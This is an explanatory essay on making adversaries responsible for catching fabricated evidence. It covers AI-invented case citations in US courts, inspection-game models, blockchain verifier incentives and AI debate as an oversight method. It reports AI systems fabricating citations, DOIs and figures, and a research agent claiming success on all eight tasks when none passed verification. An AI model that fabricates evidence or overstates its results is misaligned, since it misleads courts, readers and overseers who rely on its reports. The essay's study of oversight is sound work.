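# Making adversaries responsible for catching fabricated evidence: courts, peer review, bounties, red teams and AI debate

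## Fabricated evidence and who is expected to catch it

Courts, scientific journals and software companies all receive evidence from people who want it believed, and each depends in part on someone else noticing when some of it is invented. In late 2025, lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute filed briefs that together cited six nonexistent court decisions. Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi wrote in her June 2026 *Sanctions Order* that all four lawyers learned of this only after she could not find the cases and ordered them to explain.

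The invented cases came from AI tools. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can produce a plausible name, court and page number for a decision that no judge handed down, an error known as a hallucination. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dates the first high-profile incident of this kind in the federal courts to *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. By 17 May 2026, Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 court decisions about AI-invented material.

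Several institutions give an opponent or outsider some part in catching fabricated evidence. Courts use the opposing lawyer, journals use expert reviewers, bounty programs pay outsiders for each flaw they find, and companies hire attackers to test their defenses. AI oversight researchers have proposed a similar arrangement, in which one AI system is rewarded for exposing another's errors.

### What counts as fabrication

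Fabricated evidence is evidence that does not exist, or that a person or an AI system made up, such as a court case, a quotation, a data point, an image or a step in a proof. The US Department of Health and Human Services uses a narrower definition for the research it supports. Its rules in the Federal Register (2024) define fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", and a finding of misconduct requires that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, which excludes honest error. That restriction makes sense in a rule about punishment, but it matters much less to whoever has to catch the fabrication, because an invented case misleads a court just as badly whether a lawyer made it up or copied it from a chatbot without checking.

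Several other faults resemble fabrication but call for different checks. A chemist who misreads a scale makes an honest error about a measurement that did take place. A lawyer who quotes only the helpful half of a judge's sentence quotes selectively, but the quoted words are in the source. (The federal research rules class the omission of data as *falsification*, which is also misconduct, when it leaves the record inaccurate.) In a bad inference, the evidence is real but the conclusion does not follow from it. One filing can contain several of these faults. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven instances of misrepresented case law.

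AI systems that carry out research also make an error closely related to fabrication, in which a number exists in the system's files but comes from a different experiment, metric or run than the paper claims. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) calls this misattribution. It studied papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. The researchers labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. The obvious test for fabrication misses most of these, since a program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's output would accept 87 to 95 percent of them.

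Fabricated evidence can also support a true conclusion. One of the Mississippi lawyers stressed at her hearing that the legal propositions in her briefs were correct even though the cases were not real. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi found this irrelevant. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the earth sciences, describes an agent that put an inland city about 392 kilometers from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly right, but the agent's data did not include distance to the coast, and its answer did not distinguish this figure from those that came from data. Checking the distance on a map would not have revealed that the agent had fabricated it.

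### Where the duty to detect can rest

Any dispute over evidence has a *submitter*, who puts the evidence forward, and a *judge*, who decides what to do with it. The judge may be a court, a journal editor or, in many AI experiments, another model. Most of the institutions covered here add a *challenger*, who can dispute the evidence. Some add a *neutral checker*, a person or program with no stake in the outcome that tests evidence before or during the dispute. A *duty to detect* is an expectation, backed by some consequence, that one of these four will notice a fabrication.

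The person who submits evidence is usually the first one expected to check it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the brief's legal claims. Submitters chose the evidence and can check it more easily than anyone else, but they are also the least eager to find fault with it. A signature can also become a formality, as it did for two of the four Mississippi lawyers, who had not reviewed the briefs that carried their names.

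Giving challengers the duty to catch fabricated evidence puts it on the party with a motive to look. American law has not settled how far lawyers have this duty. Traditionally, according to the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, lawyers do not have to investigate every filing by the other side, but some judges now expect them to. In *Dec v. Mullin*, in March 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that opposing counsel's failure to spot two invented cases "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, read the remark as a warning that does not create a formal duty.

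Software can serve as a neutral checker because it has no side to favor. The Chicago court pointed out in the same opinion that lawyers can submit a whole brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases, to check its citations. But a program tests only what its designers built it to test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces a number in a paper to the run that produced it, and they note that a successful trace does not show the experiment was sound.

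The remaining check is the judge, who can act on a fabrication but often has the least time to find one. A Minnesota court that found nonexistent cases in a brief in November 2025 objected that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against them, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*.

Institutions combine these ways of assigning responsibility. Legal scholars distinguish an adversarial model, in which the opposing parties investigate the facts and the judge stays passive, from an inquisitorial model, in which the judge directs the investigation. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) notes that no real legal system is purely one or the other. American research oversight is also mixed. An individual makes an allegation, the university has to respond to it, and the burden of proof lies with the university or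 the federal health department. The department can also open its own investigation at any time. With this kind of overlap, a fabrication has to get past several people, but each of them may assume that another has checked.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

A party made responsible for catching fabricated evidence may still miss it. Its success depends largely on whether it can see the underlying material, whether it benefits from checking, what happens to evidence that nobody challenges, what consequences a false alarm has, and whether the judge can confirm that the evidence was fabricated.

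A challenger without access to the underlying material can do little more than check whether the evidence is internally consistent. An opposing lawyer with a database subscription can look up a cited case in minutes. Readers of an AI agent's report are often much worse off because, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues observe, they never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it.

Checking also takes time that the challenger could use for something else, so the reward for catching a fake matters. One federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the attorneys who had uncovered his false AI-generated citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court declined to award fees to opponents who had apparently learned of the fakes only from the court. Catching a fake can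 also benefit the challenger in other ways, mainly by helping to win the case, but a challenger who expects to win anyway gains little from it.

The *silence rule* is what an institution does with evidence that nobody challenges. It might accept the evidence, hold it back until somebody has checked it, or keep investigating on its own. Acceptance can have harsh results, as it did in a California dispute over the custody of a dog. One side's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter, the other side's lawyer repeated them in a proposed order, and the trial judge adopted the order. The ABA Journal reports that the appeals court agreed this was an error but refused to correct it for the party whose lawyer had drafted the order. Lawyers call this *forfeiture*, which means that a party loses the right to raise an error if it doesn't do so in time. The silence rule is different from the burden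 of proof. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the burden of proof as the rule for which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact, whereas a silence rule can lead an institution to accept a fact before anyone has asked for proof.

A *false alarm* is a challenge to sound evidence, including a challenge that the challenger has made up. AI critics are prone to making up challenges, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A false alarm forces the submitter to defend good work, and the judge may throw that work out. The risk is considerable even with a careful neutral checker. Among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could not verify, human annotators judged 57 percent traceable in one sample and 72 percent in another, so an institution that treated "not verified" as "false" would reject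 more sound claims than unsound ones. Penalties for false alarms reduce their number but can also deter people with well-founded suspicions. The research rules in the Federal Register are meant to avoid this by protecting a complainant who reasonably believes the allegation, but not one who knowingly or recklessly disregards information that would negate it.

A correct challenge achieves little if the judge cannot tell that it is correct. When opposing counsel and the court questioned the citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers who had cited the opinions filed purported copies of them, which ChatGPT had also generated. A court can detect such fakes by checking them against records that the lawyers do not control. If the only copy had been in the lawyers' files, the judge would have had to choose between one side's word and the other's.

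### Public records and privately held proof

The answers to several of these questions therefore depend on who holds the proof. Anyone can check some evidence against a public record, since court decisions have docket numbers and most scientific articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publication. But a challenger who doubts a laboratory measurement, an experiment log or a company's source code has to get the proof from the submitter, whom it might expose.

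*From FAIR to AWARE* describes a literature-review session in which 7 of the 21 DOIs an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. A reader can look up a DOI to learn whether the article exists. The paper also reports random numbers that passed for the output of a scientific model, but a reader who suspected this would need the agent's files to prove it.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe how this happens in litigation. A party seeking access to a proprietary system must show why it needs access, but often it could find the reason only by examining the system. For example, defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence for criminal trials, to test its reliability. Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings where it was disputed. A New Jersey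 court granted access after the defense pointed to FST, a similar program whose code a court had ordered opened in an earlier case. An audit of FST had found an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. These disputes concerned reliability rather than fabrication, but a defendant who suspected fabricated results would have faced the same obstacle.

Under the federal research rules, withholding proof hurts the submitter, rather than the challenger as in most of the TrueAllele disputes. If a scientist under investigation claims to have the records but refuses to hand them over, the refusal counts as evidence of misconduct. So does destroying records after learning of the allegation.

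### The same problem in overseeing AI

People who supervise capable AI systems increasingly have to judge work that they cannot fully check. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a standard definition, "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning or computation under assessment. A system's own report is a poor substitute for such a method. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which a research agent working from prompts alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only after the designers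 built verification gates into the system, which amounts to adding a neutral checker.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can show the machine how to do some tasks. Other tasks are ones a person cannot perform but can recognize when done well, such as a robot's backflip. Tasks are harder still to supervise when the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find unaided. This difficulty matters during training as well as afterward, because developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training will produce models that merely sound truthful.

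In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent. The judge may question the system, then decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues designed this as a baseline for measuring the value of an opponent. Their consultant had read a story that the judge had not, and argued for one of two answers to a question about it. The assigned answer was chosen to be correct half the time. Elasky and colleagues use a milder version, *open consultancy*, in which the system defends its own answer, so it is never assigned a false one. Consultancy is also common outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in effect the judge in a consultancy.

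*Debate* adds an opponent by having two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements to a judge who is less capable or less informed than they are. The judge picks one winner, so each system benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point alone. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the variant that Elasky and colleagues study, a *proposer* offers an answer and a *critic* may either attack it or agree with it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026,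 reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Even with an opponent to challenge false claims, the judge needs evidence they can trust. If the second debater had invented the two-week passport service, the first could say so, but the judge would still need a way to tell who was right. Irving and colleagues accept that debate works only if the material a debater reveals cannot itself be a lie, and that two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody ever shows the coin. Michael and colleagues used software as a neutral checker. Their judges could not read the story, but the software highlighted certified quotations from it, so the judges knew that those words appeared in it.

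## When checking pays: a model of the opponent's incentives

Most evidence is genuine, so a challenger who checks every piece will usually find nothing wrong, yet each check takes time or money. Game theorists study this trade-off with the *inspection game*. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes it as a conflict between an inspector and a party who is supposed to follow certain rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and detect any that still occur. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control in the 1960s and lists auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance among its later applications. The same model fits a challenger deciding whether to check a submitter's evidence.

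### The inspection game step by step

Suppose that a submitter can file genuine or fabricated evidence, and the challenger can check it or let it pass. Neither knows the other's choice. The submitter gains G if a fabrication goes undetected and loses P if the challenger exposes it. Checking costs the challenger c and exposes a fabrication with probability d. The challenger loses L if a fabrication goes undetected, for instance because it loses the case, and earns a reward R if it exposes one. The table gives the average payoffs.

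| | Submitter fabricates | Submitter is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger checks** | Challenger: dR − (1 − d)L − c. Submitter: (1 − d)G − dP | Challenger: −c. Submitter: 0 |
| **Challenger does not check** | Challenger: −L. Submitter: G | Challenger: 0. Submitter: 0 |

Usually, the only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses unpredictably between its two options, at rates that leave the other side no reason to prefer either of its own. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the challenger always checks, the submitter does better by being honest. But then the checks waste money, so the challenger stops, and the submitter again does better by fabricating.

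Let q be the share of submissions that are fabricated. A check costs c and has a probability qd of exposing a fabrication, which is worth L + R to the challenger. The challenger breaks even when qd(L + R) = c, which gives

q = c / (d(L + R)).

Now let p be the probability that the challenger checks. A fabrication then has a probability pd of being exposed, so on average it earns the submitter (1 − pd)G − pdP. Honest evidence earns zero, and the two are equal when

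p = G / (d(G + P)).

An opposing lawyer might need $500 worth of time to check the citations in a brief, find 80 percent of the fakes, and gain $20,000 in total by exposing one. Checking then breaks even when q, the share of briefs containing a fake, is 500 / (0.8 × 20,000), or 3.1 percent. If only 1 percent of briefs contained a fake, a $500 check would bring in $160 on average, and the lawyer would lose money by checking. If a fake gains the submitter $10,000 when it succeeds and costs $10,000 when it fails, faking breaks even when p, the chance of a check, is 62.5 percent. At that rate, with checks catching 80 percent of fakes, half of all fakes get through.

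The model applies even if the submitter intends no deception, because G can stand for the hours a lawyer saves by not verifying a chatbot's citations. It fits less well if fakes come from errors that occur at the same rate no matter how often anyone checks. If that rate is below 3.1 percent, a challenger who cares only about money will never check, and every fake will go undetected.

### Why a higher penalty may not reduce fabrication

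Suppose the penalty P in this example rises from $10,000 to $90,000. The checking rate p falls from 62.5 to 12.5 percent, but the fabrication rate q stays at 3.1 percent because it does not depend on P. The higher penalty discourages submitters at first, but challengers then find fewer fakes and check less, until fabrication breaks even again. With fewer checks, 90 percent of fakes get through instead of half.

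The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in a series of articles on crime and policing. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasts a person who stays at home because it might rain with a driver who speeds because the police might not be there. The first person's decision doesn't affect the weather, but the police react to how often people speed. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating the second problem like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. When a game has only a mixed equilibrium, a change in one player's payoffs changes the other player's behavior. The title of a follow-up article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), states the conclusion.

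Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that the result holds in some cases but not in others. Tsebelis answered in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more elaborate models, including one in which the police and the public had incomplete information about each other, and again found that penalties changed only what the police did.

The penalty reduces fabrication only if the challenger receives part of it. If $10,000 of the penalty goes to the challenger, L + R in the formula for q rises from $20,000 to $30,000, and the fabrication rate falls to 2.1 percent. An order to pay the opponent's legal fees has this effect, but a fine paid to the court does not.

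The result also depends on neither side being able to commit in advance. A challenger who credibly promised to check slightly more than 62.5 percent of briefs would make fabrication unprofitable. With the $90,000 penalty, a promise to check slightly more than 12.5 percent would be enough, so when the challenger can commit, a higher penalty makes deterrence cheaper. But the challenger would find the promise hard to keep, because once submitters stop fabricating, each check wastes $500. An auditor with a fixed budget and schedule has less reason to break it.

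Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, dropped the assumption that people calculate their best strategy. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied peers with better results. Crime usually died out when the penalty was either very high or barely above the gain from crime, and it was most likely to take over at penalties in between. This supports high penalties less than the paper's title suggests, because the simulated citizens can only copy each other. Once crime disappears it never returns, while a real submitter can think of fabricating evidence without an example to follow. In the version of the model without chance, crime rises and falls in cycles, and its average rate still does not depend on the penalty.

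Changing the challenger's costs and rewards is therefore a more dependable way to reduce fabrication. For example, software that halves the cost of a check to $250 also halves the fabrication rate, to 1.6 percent.

### When nobody checks, or checks do not deter

The mixed equilibrium disappears when the challenger has too little at stake. If d(L + R) is less than c, checking loses money even when every submission is fabricated. In the example, this happens when L + R is below $625. The challenger then never checks, and a submitter who cares only about money always fabricates, however severe the penalty. An opposing lawyer can be in this position when the claim is small or when they expect to win anyway. Unpaid peer reviewers are close to it, since a fabricated result seldom harms them.

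Checks also fail to deter fabrication when they rarely succeed. Suppose the proof is in the submitter's files and the challenger can expose only 20 percent of fabrications. With G and P both at $10,000, a submitter whose evidence is always checked still earns $6,000 on average from fabricating. The challenger gains by checking every time, but the submitter still gains by fabricating every time. Only a penalty above $40,000 would change that, so P does matter a great deal when d is low.

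A challenger may also have time for only a few checks. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes an inspector with fewer inspections than periods in which a violation could occur. Both sides still choose at random in equilibrium. If the inspector followed a predictable schedule, the other party would know when it was safe to cheat.

### Several challengers

It seems safer to have many people who could check, but each of them can leave the work to the others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose that each of N challengers gains B if anyone exposes a fabrication, and that it costs c to check. A challenger who checks is sure of B − c. One who does not check gains B unless all the others stay idle as well. The two options are equally good when the chance that all N − 1 others stay idle is c/B, so each challenger stays idle with probability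 (c/B)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody checks at all is

(c/B)^(N/(N−1)).

When the cost of checking is one tenth of the benefit, a single challenger always checks, because there is nobody else to rely on. With two challengers, each checks 90 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody checks is 1 percent. With three, that chance is 3.2 percent. With ten, each checks only 23 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody checks is 7.7 percent. This chance approaches 10 percent as the number of challengers grows.

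This calculation leaves out the submitter, who might fabricate more often if they learn that each challenger checks less. Researchers have worked out the effect of this for blockchains, where parties post claims about computations and can lose large sums if nobody checks the claims.

### The verifier's dilemma in blockchains

A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions that many computers keep jointly, without a central authority. On Bitcoin, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and collects a payment. The other miners are supposed to verify those transactions, but nobody pays them to. A miner who verifies loses time in the race for the next block, while one who doesn't risks building on an invalid block that the others will reject. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this choice the *verifier's dilemma* in *Demystifying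 incentives in the consensus computer*.

Bitcoin miners did skip verification in July 2015, when invalid versions of the ledger persisted for a time. Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, cites an official alert that a large portion of miners were building on blocks without verifying the transactions in them.

The dilemma can arise without a race. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) describes a version in which a verifier earns money only by finding errors, and so has no reason to work if there are never any. This is the inspection game when fabrication is below its equilibrium rate. Verifiers therefore have less reason to keep checking as the system works better and errors become rarer.

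A *rollup* is a network that processes transactions separately from a main blockchain, usually Ethereum, to save costs, and then reports the result there. In an *optimistic* rollup, a submitter called a proposer posts a claim about the result, and the claim becomes final without Ethereum recomputing it unless someone disputes it in time. The silence rule is therefore acceptance. If there is a dispute, the two sides narrow it down to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum can check. This makes the judge reliable, so one honest challenger is enough to defeat a false claim, but it is uncertain whether anyone will check the claim in the first place.

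*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyzes this setting with a submitter who adapts. In its example, checking a claim costs $1, and a false claim that nobody catches lets the submitter steal $1 billion. The submitter has a deposit of $1 million at risk, and each *validator* (the rollup term for a checker) has $100,000 at risk. A single validator checks 99.9 percent of claims, while each of twelve validators checks about 44 percent. The chance that at least one of the twelve checks is still 99.9 percent, but the submitter cheats almost six times as often, about 5 times in a million claims instead of 0.9. The average loss to theft rises from about $1 per claim to about $5. Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a rollup should have as few validators as possible, while allowing for some to be offline. They also expect real systems to be safer than these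 figures suggest, because some validators act out of altruism or concern for their reputation.

### Deposits and challenge periods

Rollups rely mainly on deposits, or bonds, that the loser of a dispute forfeits. A proposer's deposit is a penalty that the system can collect even from an anonymous party, and part of it can pay the challenger, so it affects both sides of the inspection game. In Mamageishvili and Felten's formula, a larger deposit reduces the rate of false claims, unlike the pure penalty in Tsebelis's argument. But it also reduces checking, so as the deposit grows, the chance that a false claim gets through can rise slightly before it falls.

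Challengers usually post deposits too, which discourages false alarms. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) similarly suggested rewarding Bitcoin miners who find errors and penalizing those who raise false alarms.

On the rollup Arbitrum, the recommended deposit to start posting claims is 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth more than $9 million at the price its documentation uses. Further deposits of 555 and 79 ETH are due as a dispute moves to finer levels of detail. The deposits are this large partly because a dispute delays everyone's withdrawals. In October 2024 the network held about $3.4 billion, and at 5 percent annual interest a week's delay would have cost its users about $3.27 million. By Arbitrum's calculation, an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. Few people have 3,600 ETH to lock up, so Arbitrum lets strangers pool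 their money to post a claim or a challenge.

A cheating proposer may be able to recover part of its deposit by secretly challenging itself. *Hollow Victory* (2025) describes how such proposers can limit their losses after someone challenges them. If the whole deposit is split equally among challengers and the cheat controls 40 percent of the challengers, it recovers 40 percent of the deposit. The usual defense is to destroy part of the forfeited deposit, but that leaves less to pay honest challengers.

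The number of challengers who receive a reward also matters. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, show that honest challengers can lose money when only one can win. If the cheating proposer sells the right to go first, it can outbid everyone through an accomplice, since it is paying itself. If a third party sells that right, competing bids use up the reward and the winner cannot recover the cost of checking. A random draw is fairer, but each challenger has to check before knowing who will win, so the deposit has to grow with the number of challengers. Paying every successful challenger removes the advantage of going first, but works only if the deposit is large enough to cover all their costs.

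A challenge period is the time people have to object to a claim. A longer period gives challengers a better chance to find a false claim and get a dispute onto the blockchain, but honest users have to wait longer for their money. Arbitrum allows seven days, which its designers regard as the longest an attacker could hold up Ethereum before people stepped in. A dispute can take another seven days, so a last-minute challenge can delay a claim for two weeks in total.

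### Planted errors and attention tests

Deposits and deadlines do not solve the verifier's dilemma, because a challenger still earns nothing when all the claims are true. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) propose a solution as part of TrueBit, a system that pays strangers to carry out computations. They reject paying verifiers for each check, because a verifier could collect the payment without checking properly. A reward for finding errors is not enough either, because nobody will search for errors they do not expect to find. TrueBit therefore offers this reward but also forces the submitter to give a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, so that there are errors to find.

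The submitter commits to two answers, one correct and one incorrect, in a scrambled form that it cannot change. A random number then determines which one it must present. Until the deadline for challenges passes, only the submitter knows which one was chosen, so a verifier can tell planted errors from ordinary answers only by doing the work. A verifier who reports a planted error wins a jackpot, and the customer receives the correct answer. A verifier who challenges a correct answer and loses the dispute forfeits the deposit.

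In the inspection game, planted errors keep the fabrication rate from falling too low for checking to pay. Mamageishvili and Felten point out that a checker would always check if false claims were common enough, but no self-interested submitter would keep making them at a loss. A designer can accept that loss and plant them deliberately. In the earlier example, the designer would have to plant a fake in slightly more than 3.1 percent of briefs to make checking every brief worthwhile. At TrueBit's rate of one in a thousand, the reward for catching a fake would have to be $625,000 to cover the cost of a $500 check that finds 80 percent of fakes.

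Rewards of that size are expensive and attract abuse. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. They call the lure of the jackpot TrueBit's "Achilles' heel". To stop one person from claiming it under many names, they halve each winner's payout for every additional challenger. But an attacker could then file a hundred challenges against a planted error, leaving honest verifiers with almost nothing, and submit a false answer after they had given up. They propose that verifiers pick tasks at random, so the attacker cannot know which answers will go unchecked. Planted errors also require someone who knows the truth and can withdraw the fake before anyone relies on it.

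*Attention tests* check the verifier directly, without using false claims. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, a validator must occasionally post a short response, at times determined by a secret key and the result of the computation. A validator who skips the computation cannot tell when to respond, and loses the deposit for getting it wrong. If a check costs $1 and the deposit is $100,000, a test about once in every 100,000 claims is enough to make checking better than guessing. The system would also have to pay validators enough to cover their costs, or they would leave. *Looking for Attention* (2025) analyzes a similar random test and finds an equilibrium in which all validators stay attentive and proposers are honest. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) argues that rollups need to reward checking, or punish inaction, whether or not anyone finds an error.

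However, these payments may not buy independent checks. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Node, Two Roles* that one operator can do the computation once and collect under many names. They calculate that a payment scheme on Arbitrum would support at most two independent operators at its default settings if the reward did not shrink as more names joined. The maximum would rise to 29 if each name had to prove that it knew a record of the computation sixteen times as long, which takes more work.

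### What rollups do in practice

The two largest optimistic rollups, Base and Arbitrum, let anyone act as a validator, and both use deposits and a challenge period. Arbitrum's protocol pays nothing for checking as such. Its documentation suggests paying proposers an annual fee of roughly 3 to 4 percent to compensate them for the capital they lock up in deposits, and describes attention tests as a possible future addition. For now, Arbitrum relies on people with money on the network, who would lose it if a false claim succeeded. In the inspection game, they have a large L and almost no R, and each can still leave the checking to the others.

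Optimism, another rollup, provides challenger software that leaves alone the claims it agrees with and disputes the rest to win their deposits. Base depends less on its challengers because a neutral check takes place before any opponent gets involved. The proposer must submit an initial proof with the deposit, either a mathematical proof or one from secure hardware. According to Base's *Challenger* specification, anyone who can produce a mathematical proof may then challenge a claim and collect the deposit, and others can cancel a challenge to a correct claim.

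Some rollups' dispute systems do not work. In October 2026, L2BEAT's *BOB*, a monitoring page for a rollup holding about $75 million, reported that BOB's dispute software was older than the network's current rules and could not resolve any dispute correctly. Only approved parties could post or challenge claims, and the required deposit was zero. In December 2025, after a bug in the proof system BOB then used, someone had to settle one claim by hand.

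Base's specification does not report how often anyone has challenged a false claim. Even a complete record that showed no challenges would be hard to interpret because, as Mamageishvili and Felten note, a validator who posts nothing may have found the claim correct or may not have checked it.

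## Fabricated citations in court: what follows when the opponent says nothing

American courts, much like rollups, generally accept a claim that nobody challenges. If one side cites a case and the other does not object, the judge may rely on it, and the losing side usually cannot complain later. This follows from *party presentation*, the principle that the parties choose the issues and supply the evidence and arguments, and the judge decides between them. The principle is looser for law than for facts. Judges may research the law themselves, so they can discover that a cited case does not exist. But they have limited time and rely on lawyers to tell them which cases matter.

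### What the rules require of each side

The lawyer who files a brief has the clearest duties. Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* in February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote that this means, at a minimum, reading the cases they cite and so confirming that they exist. A federal judge can punish a violation without a complaint from the opponent, but the penalty must be no more than deterrence requires. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a template for the states' ethics codes, forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements to a court or to leave their own earlier false statements on important points uncorrected. Neither rule requires lawyers to check the other side's citations.

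In California, a lawyer who knows of credible evidence that another lawyer has acted dishonestly must tell the state bar or a court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025). Because this duty depends on knowledge, it doesn't apply to a lawyer who never looks up the cases an opponent cites.

Before chatbots existed, according to LawNext, lawyers could fairly safely assume that the cases their opponents cited were real, and read them mostly to check whether they supported the point or were quoted out of context. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that some lawyers may have double-checked only citations that looked questionable. This was reasonable while invented cases were so rare that looking for them was hardly ever worth the effort.

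Under the rule of forfeiture, an appeals court will ordinarily not consider an objection that a party could have made in the trial court but did not. The rule encourages parties to raise errors while the trial judge can still fix them, and it stops them from saving an objection in case they lose. Forfeiture differs from *waiver*, in which a party deliberately gives up a right it knows it has. A party can forfeit an objection without noticing the error.

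### How courts began to expect opponents to check

In July 2025 Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, found fictitious citations in a filing against the City of Laredo. She noted in her order in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* that the city could have pointed them out. She did not consider the city's oversight punishable, but wrote that she expected all parties to alert the court to such errors.

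*Noland v. Land of the Free* followed in September. A leasing agent had sued two property owners over unpaid wages and commissions, lost, and appealed. Her lawyer's opening brief contained 23 quotations from court decisions, 21 of them fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words, and a few did not exist. *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) reports that the lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and then run them through Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors. He had not read the cases.

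The California Court of Appeal found the fabrications and fined him $10,000, payable to the court. The owners won the appeal and asked for their legal fees. The court refused because they had not alerted it to the fakes, which they had apparently learned of only from its order, and had not documented their fees. They might also have won more easily if they had reported the fakes. The court said it could have struck the brief or dismissed the appeal, but it considered the arguments on their merits, partly because the owners had done so. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the opinion.

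LawNext suggested that *Noland* might be the first decision to touch on a duty to detect an opponent's fakes, although *Elizondo* came seven weeks earlier. The Bloomberg Government article goes further, reading *Noland* as treating detection as part of professional competence. But the opinion has only one short paragraph on the refusal, and denying lawyers a reward for work they did not do is not the same as imposing a duty to do it.

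Other judges were more explicit. Judge Aycock, who later sanctioned the four Mississippi lawyers, told the parties in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* that she expected them to be diligent in flagging the misuse of AI. Judge Laurie Miller, who objected to being the last line of defense in the Minnesota case *Nuvola v. Wright*, discovered the fabricated citations when she looked up the key cases after the hearing. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases cited against his client. Miller referred the lawyer who had cited them to the state's disciplinary office. She did not punish the opposing lawyer, but called it an obligation of lawyers on both sides to complete "a basic cite-check of the cases cited by the other side". That passage, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to "Cite-Check … the Cases Cited by the Other Side"* quotes at length, is the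 plainest statement of a duty in any of these decisions, but it comes from a trial court.

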